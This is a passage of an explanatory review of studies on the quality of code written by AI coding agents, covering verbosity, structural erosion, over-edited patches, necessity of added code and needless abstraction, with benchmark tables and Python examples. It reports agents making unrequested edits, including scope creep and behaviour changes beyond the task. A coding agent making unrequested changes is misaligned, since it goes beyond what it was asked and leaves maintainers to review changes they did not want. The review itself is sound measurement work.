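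No agent completed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of stages. Each stage's tests include those from earlier stages, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. Leaving out the earlier tests raised GPT-5.5's figure to 28.1%.

Verbosity, the share of lines that duplicate other code or break one of the verbosity rules, averaged 0.44 across 2,869 snapshots of the agents' programs and 0.19 across 473 human projects. Only 18 of the human projects were more verbose than the average agent program. Structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in functions with a complexity above 10, averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the human projects.

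| Model | Company | Verbosity | Erosion | Stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 0.33 | 0.51 | 10.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 0.41 | 0.71 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | 0.42 | 0.66 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.43 | 0.70 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.44 | 0.75 | 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.44 | 0.75 | 7.1% |
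| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 0.44 | 0.72 | 4.6% |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | 0.45 | 0.72 | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 0.46 | 0.64 | 11.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | 0.47 | 0.73 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Spark | OpenAI | 0.48 | 0.68 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.48 | 0.76 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | OpenAI | 0.50 | 0.73 | 9.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 0.51 | 0.76 | 10.7% |
| 473 human projects | | 0.19 | 0.34 | |

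The differences between models are large. GPT-5.5's verbosity and erosion are both about halfway between the human and agent averages. Working code doesn't seem to require verbosity, since GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 passed the same share of stages with verbosity scores of 0.33 and 0.51. Newer models aren't always less verbose. Verbosity fell at each step from GPT-5.2 Codex through GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.43 to 0.48 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, though that increase is small compared with the variation between programs.

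Most models ran in their own company's tool, so some of these differences could come from the tools. Orlanski and colleagues ran three of the models in more than one tool. Kimi K2.5's erosion was 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 in three tools, and GLM 5.1's was 0.71 and 0.70 in two. These figures suggest that the model matters more than the tool, at least for how agents concentrate complexity.

The code usually got worse as the programs grew. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first and last stages, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69. Orlanski and colleagues attribute this to agents patching new logic into existing functions instead of spreading it across several, as when Claude Opus 4.7 expanded one program's `main()` function from 38 lines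 to 240.

Yet this decline explains only part of the gap between agents and people. Verbosity rose by an average of 0.0144 per stage and erosion by 0.0264. Problems average between five and six stages, so a typical run would add about 0.06 to verbosity and 0.12 to erosion, while the gaps between agents and human projects are 0.25 and 0.34. Most of the difference must therefore exist at the first stage, before the agent has any old code to work around.

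Human projects also tend to grow more verbose. Among those with at least five sampled commits, 68% were more verbose at the last one than at the first, with a median increase of 36%. The researchers calculate that agents' verbosity grows 6.6 times as fast per step and their erosion five times as fast. But an agent's stage and a human commit aren't equivalent steps, since one small fix or a year of work might separate two randomly chosen commits. Both multiples are therefore less certain than the finding that both kinds of code tend to grow more verbose.

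### Small new tools against mature projects

A new command-line tool is not an ideal match for an established project. Size alone can affect erosion because the score is a share of the whole program. In the earlier worked example, a program with one large function among five had an erosion of 0.71. Adding a hundred more of its small functions would lower the score to about 0.09, but the large function would be just as hard to read. Mature projects could therefore score better partly because they contain more simple code.

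If that were the main explanation, agents' erosion should fall as their programs grow, but it usually rises. SlopCodeBench also contains some evidence against the idea that command-line tools simply need large functions. When Orlanski and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to avoid common kinds of excess, its erosion on the same problems was 0.21, well below the human average of 0.34, and its verbosity was 0.21, close to the human 0.19. It passed fewer stages, so the cleaner programs weren't equally good replacements, but the tasks don't force an agent to write code as tangled as it does by default.

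The human sample has other advantages. The researchers chose projects that people still maintain, which leaves out those whose owners gave up, perhaps because the code had become unmanageable. Many of the projects have had years of review and repair. The agents' programs were first drafts, and most failed at least one test. The verbosity and erosion scores include failed programs, so the comparison is largely between working projects and unfinished ones.

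The choice of verbosity rules may matter most of all. Verbosity rose by 0.06 over a run, mostly because duplication nearly doubled. Duplicated lines could therefore have made up only about 0.06 of the score at the first stage, when total verbosity was around 0.41, and rule violations would make up most of the rest. By this rough estimate, the gap at the first stage depends heavily on the rules. Orlanski and colleagues' evidence is stronger for the claim that agents write more padded and tangled code by default than for the exact ratio of 2.3 to 1.

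### Signs in real repositories

If agents write worse code by default, the code in real projects should have become worse since people began using them. Orlanski and colleagues looked for this decline in 321 of the human projects, each with at least three sampled commits before January 2024 and three after. Within the same project, median verbosity rose by only 0.002 and median erosion by 0.014. After that date, 55% of the projects were more verbose and 59% had higher erosion.

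These changes are much smaller than the gap between agents and people, and some of them would probably have happened anyway, since code tends to get worse with age. The study didn't identify which commits had help from AI. A small average change could mean that few contributors used agents, or that reviewers removed the excess before accepting the code. There could also have been large changes in a few projects.

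A much larger analysis, cited in *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code*, found a clearer trend. Harding and colleagues examined 211 million lines of code changes from 2020 to 2024 and reported more duplicated code and other signs of falling quality, which they linked to the adoption of AI. Duplication was also the problem that grew most in SlopCodeBench. But the trend from 2020 to 2024 could also reflect changes other than AI, such as shifts in who was writing code and what they were building.

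### Why the findings disagree

Part of the explanation is that some tasks leave more room for excess than others. In Cotroneo and colleagues' study, two of the models were given the function's name and inputs, so they had few design choices. A four-line function is also too short to contain much duplication or approach a complexity of 10. A whole program with a free choice of structure gives a model many more chances to repeat code, add layers or put too much of the code in one function.

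Model generation is harder to separate from task size, because the studies of short functions used older models and SlopCodeBench used newer ones. Older models would probably have failed most of its stages, so there is no direct comparison. When recent agents repaired code on SWE-bench Verified, however, the median model changed fewer lines than the developers did. This suggests that task size matters more, although an existing program also gives an agent a style to follow. Researchers could test this by giving current models the function descriptions that Cotroneo and colleagues used.

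The studies also compared models with human code written for different purposes, so the same function could look concise in one study and verbose in another. A function from a GitHub project may include years of fixes for problems not mentioned in its description, which makes a model's version look short. A popular Stack Overflow answer often contains only the lines that solve the question, so a complete program looks long beside it.

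Finally, studies differ in what they count as code. Cotroneo and colleagues left comments out of their line counts, and removed usage examples, explanations and irrelevant comments that the models had added before measuring the code. Those extras may be what makes users think of models as verbose. Dou and colleagues found that failing answers usually contained more comments than passing ones. A study that includes failures and counts comments will therefore tend to find longer model code than one that leaves out both, even if the models are the same.

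## Changes to existing code: do agents edit more than they need to?

Coding agents' patches are often more than twice as long as the ones developers merged for the same tasks. In bug fixes, most of the extra length is tests. Without the tests, the agents' code is about as long as the developers', and whether it contains more unneeded code depends on how researchers check. Models over-edit most clearly when asked to fix a small bug in a short function, and some of them largely rewrite the function.

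### Small bugs with a known fix

Zhu and colleagues planted bugs in 400 Python functions, which average about ten lines of code. They gave each model a description of the task, the broken function and the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function.", and allowed it one attempt. They tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and the table shows twelve models with reasoning turned on. Excess is the share of tokens that the model changed beyond the known fix, and the last column is the cognitive complexity that it added. Both are averages over the repairs that passed their tests.

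| Model | Company | Repairs that passed | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 91.2% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 91.2% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 89.8% | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 86.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 87.5% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 85.8% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 85.8% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
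| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 85.0% | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 76.3% | 0.27 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 82.3% | 0.30 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 72.3% | 0.39 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 71.3% | 0.44 | 3.83 |

The average excess across all 50 combinations was 0.195. In a function of average length (about 110 tokens), an excess of 0.07 corresponds to inserting about eight unneeded tokens, and 0.30 to inserting nearly fifty.

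The models with the smallest excess also passed the most tests, so a correct repair doesn't require a large rewrite. This ranking is almost the reverse of SlopCodeBench's, where GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 wrote the least padded programs and the Claude models wrote some of the most tangled ones. A model that writes tidy programs from scratch may still rewrite too much of an existing function.

Excess varied widely around the average. Five leading models produced 8,195 passing repairs for a larger set of 2,000 broken functions. About a third of these repairs changed no more than the known fix, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less, but a quarter had an excess of 0.3 or more. Two kinds of extra edit, broad checks and rewritten data flow, each appeared in nearly two-thirds of the 530 repairs with the highest excess. Combining the study's figures for all 8,195 repairs gives lower shares of about 25%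 and 14% respectively.

Some extra edits changed what the function did. In one task, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that records processor use, but also changed its output from one record per line to a single list. The tests still passed, although a program that read the file line by line would probably have failed. In another, DeepSeek V3.2 needed to correct a sample count and an index in a plotting function, but it built a new figure with extra points, a curve, labels, a legend and a grid.

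The average excess also varied with the type of bug. It was highest, at 0.353, when the bug was a wrong boundary in a slice (an expression that takes part of a list), although the models repaired 87.4% of those functions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a one-token mistake like this can look like a sign of missing safeguards, so the model treats the surrounding code as unsafe too.

The request may have encouraged some of the rewriting, since "fix and complete" suggests that the function is unfinished. The model also could not know that the bug was small. When the researchers also asked the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell to 0.131, so the original wording explains some of the excess, but probably not all of it.

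Chai and colleagues (2026) built a similar test, the Precise Debugging Benchmark, which plants bugs in working programs and measures how precisely models edit them. Zhu and colleagues cite it as further evidence that a repair can pass its tests without being well targeted.

### Patches for real projects

A bug in a real project has no known smallest fix, so researchers compare the agent's patch with the developers'. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) did this for 28 systems on the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, counting the lines that each successful patch added or deleted. On average, every system changed more lines than the developers did. The median system changed 122% more lines, touched 13% more files and added 44% more cyclomatic complexity.

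The paper also gives a much higher average of 242%, but only for the four systems whose patches the researchers went on to shorten. The systems' original patches exceeded the developers' by 18%, 127%, 133% and 691%. Without SWE-agent, which had the 691% figure, the average would be 93%. The median of all 28 systems is a better guide to how much agents usually over-edit.

Some of the extra lines were changes to tests, or scripts that an agent had written to reproduce the bug, rather than part of the fix. Luo and colleagues checked the patches for these by hand. The system with the largest excess, from Z.ai, changed about 152 times as many lines as the developers, and 320 of its 341 successful patches contained such test changes or scripts. But these don't explain the whole difference. The median system had them in only seven successful patches, and five systems with none still changed 18%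 to 98% more lines than the developers.

The software around the model has a large effect on patch length. The five systems that used Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches 82% to 691% longer than the developers'. Systems that repeatedly revised their patches changed 406% more lines than the developers, against 96% for systems that didn't. The twelve systems that solved the most tasks also wrote longer patches than the twelve that solved the fewest. Luo and colleagues conclude that methods that help agents solve more tasks also make their patches longer. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the systems differed in many other ways and the effects were small relative to the variation between patches.

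*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which defined the bloat ratio, removed more of the material that could inflate the comparison, leaving out tests, new files and everything that wasn't Python. The agents' patches were still longer on average, and newer models tended to write longer ones. Two model judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled each longer patch with one or more reasons for its extra length.

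| Reason | Share of longer patches | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | About 60% | The same logic in more code, such as a loop where a built-in function would do |
| Scope creep | 50–65% | Unrequested features, reformatting, or edits to files that the developers left alone |
| Overly defensive code | 20–30% | Checks and error handling that the developers' patch lacks |
| Excessive documentation | 20–30% | Comments and descriptions that the developers' patch lacks |
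| Over-engineering | About 10% | New classes, layers or options that the fix doesn't need |

The instructions to the judges make these figures less reliable. The judges had to assume that the developers' patch was "the minimal, optimal solution" and give at least one reason for the extra length. No category covered a useful addition, so a judge who thought the agent had handled a case the developers missed would still have had to call it a fault. The paper doesn't compare the labels with the views of human reviewers. The labels show which kinds of extra code are common, but not how much of it a maintainer would remove.

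The scope creep figure is especially hard to interpret because the category includes harmless changes, such as reordering imports. In a separate exercise, the same judges looked only for differences in behaviour, across all successful patches rather than just the longer ones. They found behaviour changes unrelated to the task in a little over 10% of patches. The two figures cover different sets of patches, but the gap suggests much of the scope creep didn't affect what the program did.

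### Tests, documentation and code

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, by researchers at Microsoft, is the strongest reply to these studies. It analyses 7,660 successful runs by 18 models using GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Of these runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' fix overall, but 0.86 times as many in code alone. Of the pieces counted as extra edits, 61% were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments or formatting.

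The researchers counted every test edit as extra, because grading ignores the agents' tests. They counted other edits as extra only if the task's tests still passed without them. The 61% therefore describes where the extra edits were made and doesn't show that the tests were a waste.

To see whether the tests were useful, the Microsoft researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the agents' code across 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. Many maintainers would welcome these tests, and might well ask a developer who submitted a fix without any to add some.

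An agent can show that a test detects the bug by running it before the fix, when it should fail, and again afterwards, when it should pass. Only 8.7% of the patches with tests included such a check. In patches that contained both tests and code the task didn't need, 37.8% of the test edits referred to something found only in the unneeded code, so removing that code would mean removing or rewriting those tests too.

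### Why the studies disagree about code length

Wang and colleagues excluded tests and still found longer patches, whereas the Microsoft researchers found that agents changed slightly fewer lines of code than developers did. Both results can be right because the two groups averaged the patches differently. Wang and colleagues calculated a ratio for each task and averaged the ratios, while the Microsoft researchers added up the lines across all of a model's tasks before dividing.

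Suppose an agent fixes three bugs:

| Bug | Developers' lines | Agent's lines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| C | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 0.79 |

The average of the three ratios is 1.9, so the agent seems to write nearly twice as much code as the developers. But the totals suggest that it writes 21% less, and the median ratio of 1 suggests no difference. The Microsoft figures fit this pattern, since the ratio of the totals was 0.86 and the median for individual tasks was 1.00.

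An average of ratios shows how much agents inflate small fixes, where Zhu and colleagues also found over-editing. A ratio of totals shows how much code a project would add if it accepted every patch, but a few large patches can dominate it. If agents pad small fixes and write less than developers on large ones, both results would appear in the same data.

How the patches were averaged may not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues counted characters, so long names and comments added to their figure. They also studied older models in a different agent. The software around the model can change patch length severalfold, so the published figures aren't enough to tell how much each difference contributed.

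### Is the extra code needed?

Short code can still include things the task didn't need. The Microsoft researchers therefore compared necessity precision, the share of a patch's pieces of code whose removal makes the task's tests fail. On SWE-bench Verified, agents averaged 0.887 and developers 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly higher than the developers, four scored about the same, and three, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash, scored significantly lower.

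The agents look worse when the pieces of code from all patches are pooled, so that large patches count in full. About 26% of the agents' pieces were unneeded under the task's tests, which is high, though still lower than the developers' 33%.

Under the stronger check, which also uses short scripts to compare the program's behaviour, agents fall from 2.3 points ahead of developers to 4.5 points behind. Among patches with at least two pieces of code, they are 11 points behind. Twelve models score significantly lower than the developers and none scores higher.

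The result reverses because the stronger check takes the developers' version as its standard, so any developer code that affects behaviour passes automatically. The agents' pieces had to match what the developers had done:

| Result for the agents' untested pieces | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaved like the developers' version, so counted as needed | 1,263 | 35% |
| Changed behaviour where the developers had left it alone | 1,586 | 45% |
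| Changed behaviour in some other way | 302 | 8% |
| Made no difference that the scripts detected | 408 | 11% |

The second row is the most important for judging over-editing. An example would be an agent adding a check that rejects negative page sizes, which the developers' version still accepts. A maintainer might welcome the check or might object because another program relies on the old behaviour, and the benchmark results can't be used to tell which.

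*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* traces each piece of unneeded code to the step in the run that last changed it. Steps in which the agent wrote its fix produced 83% of the unneeded code, and steps in which it revised the fix produced 11%. Debugging produced only 154 of 3,987 pieces. Most of the unneeded code was therefore part of the agent's intended solution, rather than something it forgot to clean up.

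### Limits of the reply

The Microsoft analysis covers only patches that passed the task's tests, and the other studies also measured patch length or excess only for successful repairs. None of them measured how much agents over-edit when they fail. A failed patch may contain several abandoned attempts, and a user still has to read it to find out that it doesn't work. The missing data matter more for harder tasks, because agents fail them more often. On DeepSWE, the best model solved only 68.1% of the tasks.

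The main results also come from a single agent, Copilot CLI. In smaller comparisons with other agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, average necessity precision never differed by more than 0.016, so the necessity results probably don't depend on Copilot CLI. But the comparisons didn't cover patch length, which Luo and colleagues found varied greatly between systems using the same model. The comparisons also left out the share of extra edits that were tests, which could be very different for an agent with different instructions about testing.

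Models may also have seen the developers' fixes before. SWE-bench Verified uses public projects, and the Microsoft researchers acknowledge that its tasks may have appeared in training data. A model that remembers a fix would tend to write a patch of similar length with few extras, so agents could look more restrained on the benchmark than they would on an unfamiliar codebase.

### Longer tasks

DeepSWE's tasks are newly written, so memory is less likely to help. They also ask for new features, and the patches contain about six times as many pieces as those on SWE-bench Verified. Code made up 58% of the extra edits on DeepSWE, tests 26% and documentation 12%. The argument that agents mostly add tests therefore applies to short bug fixes but not to feature work.

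Under the task's tests, agents' average necessity precision was still about the same as developers', at 0.797 against 0.785. No model scored significantly higher than the developers, and two scored lower. Both averages could be much too low, since tests for a large feature rarely exercise every part of it. The researchers didn't apply the stronger check to these tasks, so it isn't known whether the result would reverse again.

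Models that solved more of the DeepSWE tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation between solve rate and necessity precision was −0.59, or −0.52 when the researchers compared models on the same tasks. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68.1% of the tasks with a necessity precision of 0.730, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49.6% with 0.866. However, Kimi K3 solved 66.4% with 0.822, so a high solve rate doesn't have to come with much more unneeded code. There was no such relationship on SWE-bench Verified. One possible explanation is that covering more cases makes a model more likely to pass the hidden tests on a long task, even if some of those cases turn out not to matter.

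### What both sides can accept

Agents' whole patches were 2.2 times as long as developers' fixes in one study and 2.33 times as long in the other, but both studies give good reasons not to treat that ratio as a measure of over-editing. Patch length is a poor guide even when it covers only code. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote almost the same amount of code, at 0.86 and 0.84 times as many lines as the developers, but Sonnet 5 had the higher necessity precision, 0.922 against 0.887.

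Models with similar solve rates can differ in how much unnecessary editing they do. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded pieces of code per task and Sonnet left 0.34. Zhu and colleagues found similarly large differences between models on small bugs. The two studies have no models in common, so it isn't clear whether the models that rewrite short functions also add unneeded code to real projects.

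The extra code usually changes how the program behaves. In the Microsoft study, 89% of the agents' unneeded pieces changed the program's behaviour in at least one of the cases that the scripts tried. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with a different method. Both of their judges reported that 57% of successful patches behaved differently from the developers' version. Some of those differences may be improvements, but a reviewer can't safely skip the extra code by assuming it has no effect.

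## Unrequested classes, layers and configuration

A bug fix leaves little room for new structure. In Wang and colleagues' study, model judges found new classes, layers or options that the fix didn't need in only about 10% of agents' longer patches. New programs leave far more room, because the organization of the code is left to the model. Anthropic has said that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to add unnecessary abstractions. This isn't a measurement, but a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. Measurements of needless abstraction are scarce and weak, and some of the best evidence on program structure shows agents making the opposite mistake, copying the same lines repeatedly instead of writing one shared function.

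### A test for needless abstraction

To judge whether a particular class or setting is a needless abstraction, count its present uses, then name the change it would make easier and look for a sign that the change is coming. Finally, price the indirection, which means counting the extra definitions that someone has to read to follow what the code does. An abstraction with one use is worth adding early if:

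```
chance of the change × work saved when it comes
    > cost of reading and maintaining the abstraction until then
```

The formula leaves out the time it takes to write the abstraction, since a model can do that in seconds. Nobody knows the chance exactly, but a rough estimate of the work saved is often enough to decide.

In the fifty-line CSV program, `LoaderFactory` is called in one place, always to create a CSV loader. The factory would make it easier to add another file format, but the user didn't ask for one. To learn how the program opens a file, a reader has to trace the code from `column_total` through `LoaderFactory.create`, `CsvLoader.load` and `LoaderSettings`. In the six-line version, the first line of the function opens the file.

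`LoaderSettings` also has one use, and it saves no work when someone needs to read files with a different separator. To read semicolon files with the long program, they would add an argument to `column_total` and pass it to `LoaderSettings`. With the short program, they would add the same argument and pass it to `csv.DictReader`. Each program needs two changed lines.

### When the second use arrives a week later

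The factory is a harder case if its guess comes true. Suppose that a week later a new supplier starts sending JSON Lines files, which hold one record per line in a different text format. The short program becomes:

```python
import csv
import json

def read_rows(path):
    with open(path, newline="", encoding="utf-8") as f:
        if path.endswith(".jsonl"):
            return [json.loads(line) for line in f]
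        return list(csv.DictReader(f))

def column_total(path, column):
    return sum(float(row[column]) for row in read_rows(path))
```

The short program has grown from six lines to nine. The long program needs about ten more lines: a new loader class, a new branch in the factory, another import and some code in `column_total` to choose between the formats, because that function always used the CSV loader. The factory therefore added work instead of saving it, and would have been a mistake even if the second format had been certain to arrive.

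A shared `read_rows` function would save work if twelve reports each had to read files, because a new format would require one edit instead of twelve. But the function would then already have twelve uses, so nobody would have to justify it by guessing about future needs.

Whether an early abstraction was reasonable depends on what the author knew at the time. If the original request had mentioned the second supplier, it would have been sensible to start by separating the reading from the adding. Otherwise, the separation was a guess that happened to be right when the supplier arrived a week later, and the same habit would leave unused layers in many other programs.

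A request can hint at later requirements. Orlanski and colleagues have agents extend a code search tool to more and more languages. The first specification supports only Python, but it gives every search rule a list of languages in which "python" is the only permitted value. This strongly suggests that more languages are coming, so a small table matching file extensions to languages would be justified from the start.

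A general parser interface would not be justified before the third stage. The first two stages search for exact text and regular expressions, which work the same way in any language, so there is nothing to parse. The third stage adds patterns that follow the structure of the code, in three languages at once. An agent that waited until then could design the interface around three real uses and still have it ready when the fifth stage adds Go, Rust and Java.

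### Unused and empty classes in Java

*Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* appears to offer direct evidence of needless abstraction. DesigniteJava, a tool that checks Java classes for design weaknesses, reported an average of 1,036.5 "unutilized abstractions" per 1,000 model solutions and none in the human reference solutions. At face value, this means models add about one unused class per solution.

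The setting can explain much of this. As its name suggests, the rule flags classes that no other code uses. Only 68 of the 1,000 tasks needed more than one class, and a lone class with no program around it has no callers, so the rule would flag almost any single-class answer, however sensible. The results fit this explanation, since all four models had between 1.03 and 1.06 abstraction smells per solution, although their totals for all smells ranged from 27.6 to 35.8.

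But the rule should then have flagged the human solutions too, because the two sets had a similar structure. A different tool, PMD, reported 912 utility classes (classes containing only functions that need no object) in the human solutions and an average of about 918 in the models'. It is hard to believe that nearly every model solution had an unused class and not one of a thousand human solutions did. More likely, DesigniteJava handled the two sets of files differently. This casts doubt on the paper's assumption that its tools make errors at the same rate in human and model code. Checking this would require rerunning the tool.

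The problem also affects the study's overall comparison of class design, because this rule accounts for the entire gap between the models and humans. The models' solutions had 21% more design smells than the human ones, but without the rule they would have had about 6% fewer. DesigniteJava also has a rule for "unnecessary abstraction", which is closer to what programmers mean by over-engineering. The published totals allow at most two such flags in 4,000 model solutions, but too few tasks needed several classes for this to show that the models avoid needless abstraction.

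Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, gave five models 4,442 Java tasks and checked the answers with SonarQube. Dividing their totals by the number of tasks gives these averages:

| Model | Lines per task | Classes per task | Functions per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
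| Llama 3.2 90B | 44 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 27 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

In one study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote more than twice as many classes per task as OpenCoder-8B, a small open model. The study has no human solutions for comparison, so it can't show which model's count was closer to what the tasks needed. Claude Sonnet 4 also passed the most tests in the part of the study that ran the code, and some of its extra classes may have helped.

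SonarQube flagged 661 empty classes in OpenCoder-8B's answers and 531 in GPT-4o's, about 12% and 5% of all the classes they wrote. These counts don't separate classes that a model added for no reason from placeholders. Sabra and colleagues asked for code that would compile, and a model may add an empty class to stand in for one that the task mentions but doesn't supply.

The same study found signs of too little structure. SonarQube flagged 422 methods by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 112 by GPT-4o as complex enough to need breaking up, though these were only about 1.5% and 0.5% of the methods each model wrote. All three researchers work for Sonar, which makes SonarQube, and their paper argues that AI-generated code needs tools of this kind, so they have an interest in SonarQube finding faults.

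None of these studies counts factories or other design patterns, which are named solutions to common design problems. Programmers often have these patterns in mind when they complain about over-engineering. *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns* (2026) tests whether models can write a Singleton, a class that allows only one instance of itself, when the prompt asks for it. Its introduction cites earlier work for the claim that models seldom apply design patterns correctly. Neither the test nor that claim shows how often models add patterns that nobody asked for. Researchers could measure this by giving models small tasks without mentioning structure, then counting the interfaces with a single implementation and the settings that no caller changes.

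### Systems divided into files

Structure is easier to study in larger programs, which need some. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) built five applications with MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents take on roles such as architect and engineer. The applications included a Pac-Man game, a personal finance tool and the back end of an online bookshop. All the agents ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder 480B. The researchers wrote four prompts for each application, with progressively longer requirements, which produced 20 programs.

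Every prompt asked for object-oriented code divided into modules. In preliminary trials without such instructions, the agents often wrote the whole program as a single script or put most of the work into one huge class. This is an informal observation about one framework, but the problem there was too little structure, the opposite of over-abstraction.

The instructions led the agents to create separate files, but the agents did not divide the work well among them. PyExamine, a tool that detects design problems in Python, most often flagged functions with too many branches and classes that depended on too many others. It also found related behaviour scattered across files, which Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby call a "modular mirage". The agents repeated the code for calling outside libraries instead of putting it in one local helper function, so such a program can have too many files and too few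 useful functions.

The study can't measure unrequested structure, because the prompts themselves called for classes and modules and the researchers did not compare the applications with human-written ones. PyExamine's reports also contain errors. When the researchers checked its reports on short contest solutions, they found it had flagged Python's built-in `range()` as a design risk because the programs used it so often. They don't describe a similar check for the applications.

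They also report a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law", based on a correlation of 0.94 between lines of code and the number of architectural smells. But a longer program has more places for a smell to occur. If every program had two smells per thousand lines, the correlation would be perfect and quality would be the same at every size. To show that quality declines with size, the researchers would need to show that smells per line also rise.

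### Seven flags and no helper function

The `main()` function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for the `forge` problem in SlopCodeBench is a clear example of a missing abstraction. The problem asks for a command-line tool that manages blueprints, units and other records, and extends it over eight stages. The function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its cyclomatic complexity rose from 13 to 92, with both increasing at every stage.

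At the first stage, `main()` read the user's options in six lines with `argparse`, Python's standard tool for this. By the eighth, the agent had replaced it with a hand-written loop that handles seven flags, such as `--data-dir`. The loop repeats the same two branches for each flag, one for a value separated from the flag by a space and one for a value joined to it by an equals sign. Judging from the printed part of the code, each flag takes about six lines and three decisions, or about 42 lines and 21 decisions in total.

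The agent may have had a reason to drop `argparse`. Its original setup gathered everything after the command into one list, so it would have missed flags that users typed there. But a hand-written loop doesn't need a copy for each flag. A single function can handle all seven:

```python
def read_flags(argv, flags):
    values, rest, i = {}, [], 0
    while i < len(argv):
        name, equals, value = argv[i].partition("=")
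        if name not in flags:
            rest.append(argv[i])
        elif equals:
            values[name] = value
        else:
            i += 1
            if i == len(argv):
                emit_error("validation_error", f"{name} requires a value")
            values[name] = argv[i]
        i += 1
    return values, rest
```

It has 15 lines and a complexity of 5. Adding an eighth flag would take one more entry in the list of flags, compared with six more lines in the agent's version. By the test for needless abstraction, the `read_flags` function that the agent left out is easily justified. It has seven present uses, makes an obvious and recurring change easier, and adds one short function.

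The rest of `main()` has a similar problem. After reading the flags, it uses a long series of nested conditions to choose among seven kinds of record and the commands available for each. A table that matches each record and command to a function would make the structure easier to see. This point is more debatable than the one about the flags, since some programmers find explicit conditions easier to trace.

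Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby found a milder version of this fault in code that a model wrote in one go. On 90 contest problems, Qwen3-Coder 480B wrote 11 functions that PyExamine flagged as too long, compared with one in the human solutions. When the prompt included coding standards and a template, the count rose to 13. The researchers suggest that more capable models try to handle more cases and put all the logic in one block.

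### Too much structure early, too little later

Needless layers and missing helpers can come from the same working method. At the start of a project, the agent has an empty folder and a short specification. It can add a settings class or a factory without touching existing code, and both look like parts of a serious program. Nothing yet shows which code will repeat, so any general structure is a guess.

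Several stages later, it is clearer which code repeats, but removing the repetition has become riskier. Suppose an agent has to add a fourth flag to `main()`. Copying the third flag's branches takes six lines and leaves the working code alone. Writing a shared function means rewriting the code for three flags that already work, which could break behaviour that earlier stages required. Copying is safer for that stage, and the agent faces the same choice with each later flag.

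SlopCodeBench adds to the pressure because the agent can't know that more flags will follow. Agents changed an amount of code equal to an average of 97.4% of the program's size early in a problem and 29.5% late. Some of that drop occurs because the same edit is a smaller share of a larger program, but the drop is also consistent with agents adding code without reorganizing what is there, as is the near-doubling of duplicated code.

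Sabra and colleagues suggest another reason for overgrown functions, though they didn't test it. A model writes one token at a time without tracking the complexity of the whole function, so a series of reasonable additions can make the function too complex. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also write one token at a time and produced much less tangled programs than the other models in SlopCodeBench.

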